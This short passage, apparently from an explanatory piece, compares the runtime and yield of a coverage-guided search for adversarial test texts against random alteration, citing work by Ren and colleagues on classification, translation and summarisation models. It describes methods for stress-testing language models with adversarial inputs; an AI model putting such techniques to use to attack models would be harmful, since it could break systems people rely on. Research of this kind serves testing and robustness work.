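Guided search also takes time. With all three criteria, it took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and 7,702 seconds, or more than two hours, on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues compare the methods by the number of texts they generated and give no times for random alteration, which could generate more texts in the same time because it doesn't have to calculate coverage. With 29% more texts, it would find about as many adversarial ones as the guided search.
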